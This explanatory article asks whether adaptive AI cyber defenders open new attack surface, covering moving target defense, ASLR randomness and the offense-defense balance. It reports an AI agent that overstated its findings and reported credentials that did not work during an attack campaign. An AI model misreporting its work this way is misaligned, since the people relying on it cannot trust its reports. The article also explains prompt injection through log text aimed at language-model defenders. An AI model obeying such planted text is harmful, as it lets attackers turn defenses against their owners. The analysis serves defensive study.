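# Do adaptive AI defenders create new attack surface of their own?

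## What an adaptive AI defender is and what counts as attack surface

An adaptive defender is software that protects a computer system by changing it while it runs. It may block traffic from an address, cut a laptop off from the office network, move a service to another machine or install a fix. Unlike a password check, which stays the same until an administrator alters it, an adaptive defender makes changes itself, either on a schedule or in response to something it has detected. A defensive agent is an adaptive defender in which an AI model chooses the action and other software carries it out.

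The usual reason for wanting an adaptive AI defender is speed. Attackers automate their techniques, and a response that waits for a person to read an alert may come too late. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide for security staff, lists matching attackers' speed as one benefit of automating the response. Some researchers also aim to remove the attacker's advantage of time. In *Investigating the Application of Moving Target Defenses to Network Security*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues propose a network that keeps changing, because an attacker can study a static network and choose when to strike.

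An adaptive defender has to read data about the system, and some of that data comes from the attacker. An attacker who works out how the defender reacts may be able to make it block customers or shut down a healthy server. A self-harming action is one like these, where an attacker causes the defender to damage its own system. Whether this possibility counts as new attack surface depends on the definition of the term, which people use loosely.

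### Attack surface, vulnerability and failure

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can affect it by sending it something or acting on it. The definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes points from which an attacker can extract data.

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines attack surface precisely. It models a system as a set of states and the actions that move it between them, some of which take in data from the environment or send data out. The attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of methods (pieces of code) through which data enters or leaves the system. C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, over which an outsider connects. I is the set of stored items, such as files, cookies and database records, that the system and the outsider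 share.

The stored items matter a lot for defenders because an attacker who can write to a file that a program later reads doesn't need a connection to the program. Manadhata and Wing also count code that receives outside data through other code, which they call an indirect entry point.

They also prove a simple theorem about two systems, A and B, that are alike except that A's surface contains everything in B's and something more. Every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks. A new version of a program that only adds resources therefore has a larger surface than the old one. They define a potential attack very loosely, as any run of the system in which data crosses the boundary, harmful or not. Manadhata and Wing grade each point on the surface by weighing the damage an attacker could do through it against the effort of gaining access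 to it. Code that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than code that runs as an ordinary user. Defensive software often needs such rights, so its entry points tend to count heavily.

Attack surface is distinct from vulnerabilities, which are flaws, and a system's attack surface can be large or small regardless of how many flaws it has. NIST's page for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, from a US center that coordinates the handling of security flaws, uses a broader definition that includes problems arising from design decisions or from unexpected interactions between systems. The broader definition suits adaptive defenders, which can do exactly what their makers intended and still be open to abuse.

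The third term is failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines it as any departure from correct service, whether or not the underlying fault is malicious. In discussing attack surface, it helps to reserve the word for harm that no attacker caused, such as a bad update, a wrong setting, or a false alarm that takes a shop offline.

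### From a log line to a blocked machine

The defender's telemetry consists of measurements, logs of requests and records of events on devices. For example, if a program on an accountant's laptop tries to sign in to servers the laptop has never contacted, both the laptop and the servers record the attempts. Much of this telemetry comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which, according to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, continuously collects data from laptops, servers and other devices, analyzes it for signs of a threat and can respond automatically. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists EDR logs first in its detailed guidance, ahead of logs from network devices.

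The records then go to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects logs in one place and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. The sign-in attempts depart from the baseline, so the platform raises an alert. This detection stage can fail when an organization collects too few logs or too many. An organization that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, to use the Australian Cyber Security Centre's example, misses whatever happens on the other two. Collecting everything, which is the more common mistake according to the same guidance, produces so many false alerts that staff stop paying attention.

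The alert then goes to the security operations center, the team and tools that watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) includes detection, analysis and response in the center's work. An analyst decides what to do about the alert, and might first call the accountant or find out that the IT department installed new software that morning. Alternatively, a response platform (SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response) matches the alert to a playbook, a list of steps that someone wrote in advance for this type of event.

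In the last stage, the defender acts automatically, typically by quarantining the machine, blocking some of its traffic or revoking the user's credentials. If the alert was wrong, the action affects someone doing ordinary work, which is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of disruption to services. In a shorter edition for executives, the centre advises organizations to get their alerts right before they automate any response. It also describes automated actions as a complement to human responders.

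An attacker influences the first stage because the telemetry records the attacker's sign-in attempts, file names and the contents of web requests. Only the last stage changes the system. The more of the path between these stages is automated, the more directly the attacker's input leads to a change.

### Four kinds of adaptive defender

The simplest kind makes scheduled changes. A clock or a random number generator triggers each change, so the defender doesn't need to judge whether an attack is under way. Most research on this approach is called moving target defense, which means repeatedly changing properties of a system, such as addresses, paths or memory layout, so that what an attacker has learned is no longer true. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, lists network addresses, port numbers, operating systems and virtual machines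 (simulated computers that share one physical machine) among the things that designers have moved. Some moving target designs also react to alerts.

Ordinary defenders follow fixed rules. Examples include a response playbook and a firewall that blocks an address after a set number of suspicious requests. Because a person wrote the rules and can read them, mistakes are easier to find, but the defender's behavior is also easy to predict, both for the people who run it and for attackers.

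A third kind learns its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The program plays many rounds against attacks, normally in a simulated network. After each action it receives a score, which might be lower when an attacker takes over a machine or a service stops. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The resulting policy is stored in the numbers inside a neural network, not as written rules, and it is hard to say beforehand what it will do with an observation unlike those in training.

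Language-model agents take telemetry as text, along with the operator's written instructions, and produce the next step, often as a command for another tool to run. They can handle alerts that no playbook covers. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) includes designs for both reinforcement-learning and language-model agents in mobile networks, where the task is to manage "slices", separate virtual networks that share the same equipment. A single product may combine categories, using a learned model to spot odd behavior and a fixed playbook to respond to it.

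Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, a problem that the other kinds do not have in this form. The model receives the operator's instructions and the data under examination as one run of text, with no hard boundary between them inside the model. Text that someone has placed in the data can therefore change the result if the model treats it as an instruction or a trusted fact. This is a particular problem for defenders because telemetry is full of text that strangers chose, such as a username typed into a login page or a field in a web request. Even a failed request may leave its text in a log. How often an injection succeeds depends on the model and the safeguards around it. A firewall rule that compares an address with a list does not have this weakness because it does not interpret wording.

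### Scheduled and triggered change

What triggers a defender matters more to its attack surface than how clever it is. Cho and colleagues sort moving target defenses into time-based ones, which act at fixed or varying intervals; event-based ones, which act when they detect or predict an attack; and hybrids of the two.

An event-based defense changes the system when it detects suspicious behavior. An attacker who stays below the detection threshold can therefore keep the system from changing, and one who crosses it on purpose can choose when the change happens and perhaps which part of the system it affects. A time-based defense prevents both because its changes don't depend on what the attacker does. However, it makes unnecessary changes when nobody is attacking. Changing too often degrades the service, while long intervals give an intruder time to work. Hybrid defenses react to alerts but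 also limit the time between changes, so an attacker who escapes detection still faces a system that keeps changing.

Zhuang and colleagues designed one defender that makes only random changes and another that also reacts to signs of attack. They argue for combining random changes with reactions, partly because they predict that the random changes would help mask the reactions and slow an attacker trying to learn how the defender responds. They also argue that false alarms do little harm, since responding to one leaves the network working and takes no more effort than a random change. That is reasonable for their simulated defender, whose only action is to replace a virtual machine with a fresh copy, but it doesn't apply to a defender that can revoke a manager's credentials or block a supplier.

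A scheduled defense need not take input from the attacker, so its trigger is not a way in, but it can still have other weak points. Some designs move addresses through a central controller that sets the routes for the whole network. Farooq and Zhu describe such a controller as a single point of control that would let whoever takes it over redirect or drop traffic.

### A test for new attack surface

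A defender adds attack surface of its own if an attacker can cause harm through an input that had no effect before the defender was installed.

The record of a failed login has no effect on a system where no program reads it. If a defender locks an account after several failures, the same record can help lock out the account's rightful owner. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the code that reads the log is a direct entry point because it takes in data from a stored file, and an outsider can add to that file through the login page. Under their definition, almost any added program enlarges the attack surface. The test is stricter because it requires harm, which excludes entry points that an attacker can't use to cause damage.

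The other condition, that the input had no effect before, excludes weaknesses that the defender fails to fix. In the design by Zhuang and colleagues, each service has a component that stores the current locations of the services it depends on, and an intruder who takes over the service can use it to find them. This limits the defense, but it exposes little that was safe before, because in a static network the intruder would have found the same services at fixed addresses.

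A defender can add attack surface and still be worth having. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) point out in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that uninstalling security software reduces a system's attack surface without necessarily improving its security.

Three cases are harder to classify with this test. One is a firewall that blocks any address from which an attack seems to come. The sender of a network packet fills in the return address, and for some kinds of traffic nobody verifies it. An attacker can therefore enter the address of a customer, or of an outside server that the organization relies on, and the firewall will block it. Without the firewall's rule, the false address would not have cut that customer off, so the rule creates new attack surface, even though the firewall has no coding error and follows the rule exactly. This verdict depends on how much evidence the rule requires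 before the firewall blocks an address. If the rule counts only connections in which the other side has shown that it can receive replies, forgery mostly stops working, and the attacker can block only the address they are using, along with anyone who shares it.

The second case is a language-model assistant that only writes summaries for analysts. It has no authority to take actions itself, but it still meets the test, because text in the logs can now alter the summary, and an analyst who relies on it may close a real alert or isolate a healthy machine. The "no effect before" part of the test needs some caution, since misleading log entries could always fool an analyst who read them directly. But planted text can now also change how the summary describes all the other entries. The size of the problem depends on how often analysts check the original records, and summaries exist largely to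 save them from doing so.

In the third case, a faulty update to defensive software stops the machines it runs on, as a CrowdStrike update did around the world in July 2024. No attacker supplied an input, so this is a failure and adds nothing to the attack surface. The defect may still count as a vulnerability, since several of NIST's collected definitions include weaknesses that can be triggered by accident. The case also gives some idea of the damage that software with deep privileges can do when it runs on many machines. If an attacker could tamper with updates in transit, the update channel would count as attack surface.

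## The argument that adaptive defense removes the attacker's advantage

Many people who want AI defenders start from the belief that attackers have the upper hand. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, write that the balance has long leaned toward attackers and that AI agents could tip it completely unless new kinds of AI-assisted defense appear. The argument that an adaptive defender would remove the attacker's advantage has four premises:

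1. Attackers have the advantage because systems stay the same, which lets them study a system at leisure and reuse what they learn, and because one weakness is enough for them.
2. A system that changes before attackers can use their knowledge removes the advantage.
3. AI agents can choose and make such changes quickly without breaking the service.
4. The defender doesn't open new ways in that outweigh the gain.

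The argument needs all four premises, though a weaker conclusion can hold without one of them. For instance, if movement only slows attackers down, an adaptive defender would still reduce their advantage.

### Who has held each premise

The first two premises come from research on moving target defense. *Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer, 2016), a review from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, gives two reasons why attackers have the easier job. An attacker often needs a single flaw, while the defender has to find and fix every one. Systems are also static. Millions of machines may run identical copies of a popular program, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. An attacker can likewise study a copy of defensive software and look for something it misses. Okhravi and colleagues see moving targets as a promising way to restore the balance, but their claim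 is weaker than premise 2. They say that movement makes attacks harder and more expensive, and that no defense protects against everything.

The premise about AI agents is newer. Adkins and colleagues imagine AI-assisted defense developing in four overlapping phases. First, AI helps more researchers find flaws. Companies then make the search routine. Next, software makers patch flaws automatically before release. In the last phase, which they call the self-healing network, an organization's own agents find and patch flaws in the software it is running, including other companies' software, without waiting for the vendor. They describe this as speculation and ask whether such patches would be correct and compatible with the rest of the system.

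In *The Rise of AI Agents*, a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, Wong and Saade (2025) argue that agents already help overstretched security teams detect threats and respond faster, although they want agents to support analysts, not replace them. The US government's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

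None of these works defends the last premise, and two give reasons to doubt it. Okhravi and colleagues warn that a program that rotates among several operating systems is exposed to the flaws of each. Wong and Saade list security risks in every part of an agent, from its input data to its memory.

### The case for the attacker's advantage

Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, trace the attacker's advantage to networking. In the 1970s an organization could protect a computer by locking the room and vetting the people with access. Once it connected the computer to others, distant strangers could try to get in. Software makers added to the advantage by selling products that couldn't withstand an attack, and they faced little penalty for it.

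In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments for the attacker's advantage from earlier writing. According to these arguments, attackers choose whom, when and why to strike, and their targets are easy to find. Defenders have more bureaucracy and have to keep their systems reliable. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that exploiting an existing flaw takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense.

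Attackers benefit greatly from needing only one weakness. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the defender has a 99 percent chance of fixing each one in time. If those chances are independent, the probability of fixing all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one flaw is not fixed in time.

Only some of the arguments for the attacker's advantage depend on systems staying the same. A system that keeps changing is harder to find, and an attacker who waits for a convenient moment may discover that their preparation is out of date. But constant change doesn't reduce bureaucracy, and it makes reliability requirements harder to meet. So even someone who accepts all of these arguments has reason to accept only part of premise 1.

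### The case against it

Lohn also collected nine arguments for the defender. Defenders own the system, so they decide which programs run on it and which machines may connect. They can watch their own networks, while an intruder arrives knowing much less about them. They can also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems with no ordinary users, so anyone who touches one is probably an intruder. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend building honeypots to attract AI agents and record how they operate.

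After getting in, an intruder usually still has to find the valuable data, obtain the credentials to reach it and copy it out, and the defender may notice at any step. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed. The intruder then stays hidden throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent. If better monitoring cuts the chance at each step to 80 percent, the total falls to about 11 percent. Real steps aren't independent, since a monitor that misses a trick once may miss it every time. Still, an intruder who has to stay hidden at every step faces the same kind of compounding odds as a defender who has to fix every flaw. Mittelsteadt and colleagues likewise report that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances.

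Other researchers doubt that attackers have a general advantage. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, examines Stuxnet, the sabotage program used against Iran's nuclear facilities, and argues that any measure of the balance must include both the value and the cost of an operation to each side. Slayton also finds that an organization's skill matters a great deal, and that the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is physical equipment. Huntley and Shives (2025) cite Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that people mistake how easy it is to deceive someone online for how easy it is to attack.

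The data are mixed. The time organizations take to detect and eject an intruder fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen, according to figures Healey and Jain cite from the security firm Mandiant. Yet losses have kept rising, and the median loss per incident is about 15 times its 2008 level, according to figures they cite from the research firm Cyentia. Over the same period, the largest companies became a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses became twice as likely.

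Premise 1 does not easily explain that split between large and small companies, because both run much of the same software and it is equally static at both. The difference in their records fits better with Slayton's emphasis on organization. Attackers do seem to have an advantage over defenders with little money or staff, but static systems explain only part of it.

### Why movement doesn't fix a single weakness

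Premise 1 combines a claim about what the attacker knows with a claim about how many flaws exist. Movement can make the attacker's knowledge of flaws outdated, but it doesn't reduce their number.

Suppose an online shop has a badly written search box that lets visitors send commands to the shop's database. The shop could change its network address every hour and its operating system every night, but the faulty search box would move with it. Attackers could still find the shop because customers need to be able to find it. Okhravi and colleagues use this kind of flaw as an example of what changing platforms typically can't stop. A stolen password would also keep working after each move.

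The remedies for this part of the problem are fewer flaws, or more defenses behind the first one so that a single successful attack gains little. An adaptive defender can help with both by installing fixes and isolating machines, but neither remedy requires the system to keep changing.

Movement may also weaken one of the defender's own advantages, knowing what normal activity looks like, because a network that keeps changing can be harder for its own staff to follow. Okhravi and colleagues tell designers to hide the added complexity from the people who operate and maintain the system.

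### Does speed help both sides equally?

If attackers and defenders speed up equally, neither gains an advantage. In the best-documented early case of an AI agent speeding up an attack, a spying operation used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which detected the operation in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

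The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At its busiest, it made several requests a second. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. Most of the tools were ordinary and freely available, so the gain came from running them quickly and in parallel.

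Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the case is a poor guide to how well the targets' defenses performed. Newer models are more capable. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite tests from April 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, although the simulated networks were small and weakly defended.

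Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but defenders' mistakes tend to have worse consequences. An attacker whose agent reports a bad password loses a few minutes, while a defender whose agent revokes the wrong credentials may stop a hospital ward from opening its records. This need for reliability limits how fast defenders can let their agents act.

Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, argues that defenders nevertheless gain more from automation. Maschmeyer says AI models struggle with the creative deception that attacks require but are good at the pattern recognition that detection relies on. The 2026 tests weaken the claim about deception, though attacking a weakly defended network may not require much of it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also argues that defenders have the better long-term prospects, especially large organizations and security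 vendors with a lot of telemetry. It predicts that attackers will benefit first, because slow compliance procedures delay the adoption of new defenses. CSET also thinks defenders could gain the advantage by imposing delays on attackers, provided they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

### The gap between finding flaws and fixing them

So far, defenders are not keeping up very well. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to each project's maintainers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that as of early November 217 flaws were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers, a repair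 rate of about 4 percent. The analysis behind the article, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes.

The 4 percent figure is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on its disclosure dashboard, about 12 percent of those reported, because it includes every fix maintainers have released, not just entries marked "fixed". More than half of the ledger's entries are less than two months old. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade article, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Companies that control their own code seem to patch faster. In a May update, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo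 Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Even at 12 percent, repair is much slower than discovery, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Bad reports add to that work. VulnCheck describes a batch of 34 reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Once a fix is out, every organization that uses the software still has to install it.

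An attacker who finds a flaw benefits as soon as they can exploit it, while a defender benefits only after someone has confirmed the flaw and written, released and installed a fix. Faster discovery alone therefore favors attackers, at least until repairs catch up. This gap predates AI agents. Figures that Healey and Jain collected show that the typical time before attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. The median time companies took to resolve serious flaws also fell, from 112 days in 2017, but only to 37. Healey and Jain suggest that faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry. The figures fit equally well with attackers getting better at exploiting flaws, and defenders have less time in either case.

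A backlog of reported flaws doesn't prove that attackers are exploiting them. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Anthropic also withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. But more than 1,600 entries in the ledger are duplicates, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people find the same flaws while the reports are pending.

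These figures mostly count against the self-healing network that Adkins and colleagues imagine. Writing a correct patch for someone else's program is among the slowest jobs for a defender. Blocking an address or isolating a machine takes seconds, but the ledger does not record how well agents do either. A defender that can shield a faulty program while its maintainers work on a patch might make the backlog less dangerous.

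### What evidence would test the other premises

Researchers can test whether movement removes the attacker's advantage by comparing a moving system with the same system kept still. The attackers should know that the system moves, because real attackers would find out and adjust. The comparison should also include attacks that don't depend on anything that moves, like the one on the shop's search box. Otherwise it will measure only how well movement stops the attacks it was designed for.

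Speed alone does not establish the premise about AI agents, because an agent that shuts down every machine at the first alert stops the attack but also halts the business. A useful trial has to measure both how many attacks the agent stops and how much service ordinary users lose. It should also test the agent on networks that differ from those in its training, against attackers who change their tactics.

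Testing premise 4 requires comparing the losses a defender prevents with the losses from attacks that work only because the defender is there, such as forged traffic that makes a firewall cut off a customer. An outage that an agent causes by its own mistake belongs under premise 3. A trial can't measure the harm attackers cause through a defender if its simulated attackers never try to manipulate the defender. Published cases of attackers turning automated responders against their owners can fill some of the gap by showing how much damage is possible, but they don't show how often attackers succeed.

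## How moving target defense works and what it requires

Premise 2 of the argument is that a system removes the attacker's advantage if it changes before attackers can use what they have learned. Moving target defense is the attempt to build such systems. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely which attacks it can stop and how fast a system must change to stop them.

### What a defender can move

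In their *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets*, Ward, Gomez and colleagues (2018) sort the techniques into five groups according to what changes:

- Data. A program can scramble stored values with a random number, so that a value an attacker has overwritten turns into nonsense when the program unscrambles it.
- Software. Copies of a program can do the same job with their instructions in a different order, so that an attack built on one copy may fail on another.
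- Runtime environment. The operating system can change what it presents to a program, including where in memory it puts the program's code and data.
- Platforms. A service can move between operating systems or types of processor.
- Networks. Machines can change their addresses, and traffic can change its route or protocol.

Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, call memory-layout randomization the most mature and widely deployed of these techniques.

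### Memory-layout randomization

A running program keeps its code and data at numbered addresses in memory. Some programming errors let an attacker overwrite part of that memory and make the program jump to code of their choice, but the attacker needs to know where that code is. Before systems randomized these addresses, useful code sat at the same address on every machine that ran the same software, so attackers could find it by studying their own copy.

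Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts the code in a random place in memory. The first version came out for Linux in 2000, and all the main desktop operating systems now use some form of it. The simplest kind shifts large blocks of memory by a random amount but keeps the arrangement inside each block the same, so an attacker who learns one address in a block can work out the rest.

ASLR, the standard example of a moving target defense, doesn't move much. Linux picks a new layout when a program starts. Windows and macOS choose where to place shared libraries, which hold code that many programs use, only when the machine boots. A server program that runs for months therefore keeps the same layout the whole time. The success of ASLR is good evidence that hiding things from attackers and making machines differ from each other help, but much weaker evidence that continued change does.

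*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured how random memory layouts are on Linux, Windows 11 and macOS by recording millions of memory positions. It reports the results in bits, where N bits correspond to 2ᴺ equally likely positions. On an older Linux kernel, libraries had 28.8 bits. On a newer one, libraries larger than two megabytes had only 19, or about 900 times fewer positions, because a change that sped up memory handling also left fewer places where a large library could start. Libraries on Windows 11 also had about 19 bits. On a Mac with an Apple processor, the main program had fewer than 12, or about 3,000 positions.

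### How a secret key protects a service

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes these defenses with a single model. The defender picks a secret key at random and uses it to transform the service. The transformed service answers ordinary requests as before, but an attack written for the original version fails. In ASLR, the key is the random shift. The model assumes the attacker already knows of a flaw the defender has missed, so the attacker lacks only the key.

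To attack the transformed service, an attacker probes it to learn about the key, builds an attack that fits the key and then launches it. The attacker can take as long as they like if the key never changes, but if the defender changes it before the attack is complete, the attack fails because it fits a key that is no longer in use.

Farooq and Zhu write that each change "effectively resets the attacker's information". In the model, a new key resets only what the attacker knows about the key, and some attacks don't depend on it. Evans and colleagues sort attacks into five classes and judge how much a changing key helps against each, compared with a key that is secret but fixed:

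| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Benefit of changing the key |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that the key doesn't affect | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the key to the attacker's input | None |
| Guessing | Tries keys, or finds an attack that works for many keys at once | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Sends a request that reveals the key, then attacks | Some, if the key changes very often |
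| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece with many probes | Possibly large |

The faulty search box in the online shop is an example of circumvention. Deputy attacks are possible because the running program usually has to contain the code that applies the key, and an attacker may find a way to use that code.

Both attacks do only harm that would have been possible without the defense, so they don't meet the test for new attack surface. They put the attacker back where they would have been against the original service. The same is true when an attacker turns the movement off with a bad configuration, which Ward and colleagues list among the ways moving targets fail.

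### Why constant movement barely slows a guesser

A 16-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. If the key stays the same and an attacker can learn about it only by guessing, each wrong guess rules out one value, and the attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average.

Now suppose the defender picks a new key after every guess. Wrong guesses no longer rule anything out, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, so the attacker needs 65,536 guesses on average. Changing the key more than once between guesses adds nothing. Movement therefore at most doubles the attacker's work, as would making the key one bit longer. Evans and colleagues reach the same result and add that doubling is worth little, because an attack on a short key is quick anyway and an attack on a long key already takes a very long time.

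Constantly changing the key also means the attacker is no longer certain to succeed. An attacker is sure to find a fixed key within 65,536 guesses, but has a 37 percent chance of not having found a constantly changing key after that many.

Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which guessing broke 16-bit memory randomization on a web server in 216 seconds on average, at about 150 guesses a second. Changing the layout after every guess would have raised the average time to about seven minutes. Adding randomness would have helped far more. At the same rate, guessing would take about half an hour on average against the 19 bits that large Linux libraries now have, and about 18 days against the 28.8 bits they had before.

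A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so tens of thousands of guesses should be noticeable. Evans and colleagues suggest changing the key after a crash or when a monitor flags a suspicious request. They also favor changing it on a schedule, because a skilled attacker may avoid setting off those triggers.

### When the attacker needs time to prepare

Changing the key helps much more when the attacker has to learn it in pieces, because a new key makes the earlier pieces useless. Evans and colleagues give the example of instruction-set randomization, which encodes a program's instructions with a key so that any code an attacker inserts comes out as gibberish. The four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values, but in some versions of this defense the attacker can test one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker can find a fixed key in at most 4 × 256, or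 1,024, probes.

If the defender changes the key after every m probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes within one such stretch or start again. Let P(m) be the chance of doing so. For stretches of up to 256 probes, P(m) is the number of ways to choose four items from m, divided by 256⁴. After j stretches, the attacker's chance of having succeeded is 1 − (1 − P(m))ʲ. Here are the results at 150 probes a second, the speed of the web server experiment:

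| New key after | Chance of success per stretch | Probes for a 90 percent chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | Under 1,024 | Under 7 seconds |
| 100 probes | 1 in 1,100 | 250,000 | 28 minutes |
| 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 2.1 million | 4 hours |
| 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 20 million | 36 hours |
| 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 40 billion | 8 years |

Evans and colleagues call changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because a persistent attacker still gets in fairly soon. But if someone is watching for crashes, it is a big improvement for the attacker to need half an hour instead of seven seconds. They also report that changing the key every tenth of a second slowed programs by 14 percent on average. At 150 probes a second, the attacker would then get 15 probes per key and need about eight days for a 90 percent chance of getting in.

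Defenders can also combine two kinds of randomization. If the memory layout has 24 bits of randomness and the attacker could otherwise find the instruction key one byte at a time, the attacker now has to guess the layout and a key byte together, a total of 32 bits, because a crash doesn't show which guess was wrong. Most of this benefit disappears if the attacker finds a way to test the two separately. Evans and colleagues also caution that a careless combination may create openings that neither defense has alone.

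### Coverage

Hobson and colleagues say a moving target must meet three conditions: coverage, unpredictability and timeliness. They write S for the part of the attack surface that stays still and D for the part that moves. They rely mainly on two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(D) measures, in bits, how uncertain the attacker is about D. The mutual information I(D;S) measures how much someone can learn about D by knowing S, and it is zero if they can learn nothing.

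Coverage means that the defender moves everything that matters. The formula is

I(D;S) = 0 and ¬expl(S),

where ¬expl(S) means that an attacker can't exploit the static part on its own. It might seem simpler to measure the share of the attack surface that moves, but that can be very misleading. If half of a system moves and the other half gives away where it went, the system is no safer than one that stays still. Hobson and colleagues therefore treat coverage as all or nothing.

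ASLR did not meet this condition on many Linux machines. The operating system moved the libraries but left the main program at a fixed address unless its developers had built it to be moved, and many hadn't. Attackers could then use code from the main program without having to find anything that had moved.

### Unpredictability

The condition for unpredictability is H(D) ≫ 0, which means that the attacker faces many possibilities. Hobson and colleagues don't set a threshold because the amount of unpredictability needed depends on how many guesses an attacker can make. If some states are more likely than others, the effective number of possibilities is smaller than the number of possible states.

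Some moving target designs, for example, protect a cloud service by regularly giving it a new internet address, which the defender passes on to registered customers. An attacker who wants to flood the service with traffic then has to find it again. In *Predictability of IP Address Allocations for Cloud Computing Platforms*, Almohri, Watson and Evans (2019) investigated whether attackers could predict the new addresses. For six weeks or more, they requested addresses from Amazon's and Google's cloud services, as any customer can, and recorded the ones they received.

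Google assigned only 42 different addresses in 29,025 allocations. Some came up more often than others, so the entropy was about 4.9 bits, equivalent to choosing at random from 29 equally likely addresses. Amazon's count ranged by region from 2,143 in São Paulo to 38,744 in Virginia.

Almohri and colleagues then used the first 70 percent of each record to predict the rest, in a simulation where a defender repeatedly moved five servers to new addresses. Within a single region, trying the most common blocks of addresses first worked best of the three methods they tested. In Virginia, the most varied region, finding all five servers typically took about 27,000 guesses. The current internet address system has more than four billion addresses, but an attacker who has done this analysis can ignore nearly all of them, and scanning software can check 27,000 quickly. The search took longer when the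 defender drew addresses from several regions, but it was still practical.

These results may overstate the danger because the addresses used to make predictions came from the same accounts as the addresses being predicted. A real attacker would have to predict another customer's addresses from their own, which may be harder if a provider gives different customers different parts of its address pool. The providers may also have changed their methods since 2019. But attackers do look for such patterns. *Cloud Watching* (2023), which used decoy servers to study attacks on cloud services, found that scanners predict the structure of networks to choose their targets.

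Cloud providers could make prediction harder. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) proposes a policy for assigning addresses that limits how quickly an attacker can collect them, even with many accounts. A customer who relies on moving addresses can't adopt this policy alone, because the provider decides who gets which address.

A random choice can also fail if the attacker can recognize the result. In *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026) ran a service on Amazon's cloud that rotated among four versions of the programming language Python. One version responded about a third of a millisecond more slowly than the others, enough for an attacker in the same cloud region to identify it. They also tested a system with 27 combinations of web server, Python version and database. Because the databases responded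 at different speeds, an attacker with fairly imprecise measurements could narrow the 27 combinations to nine, and one with precise measurements could narrow them to three.

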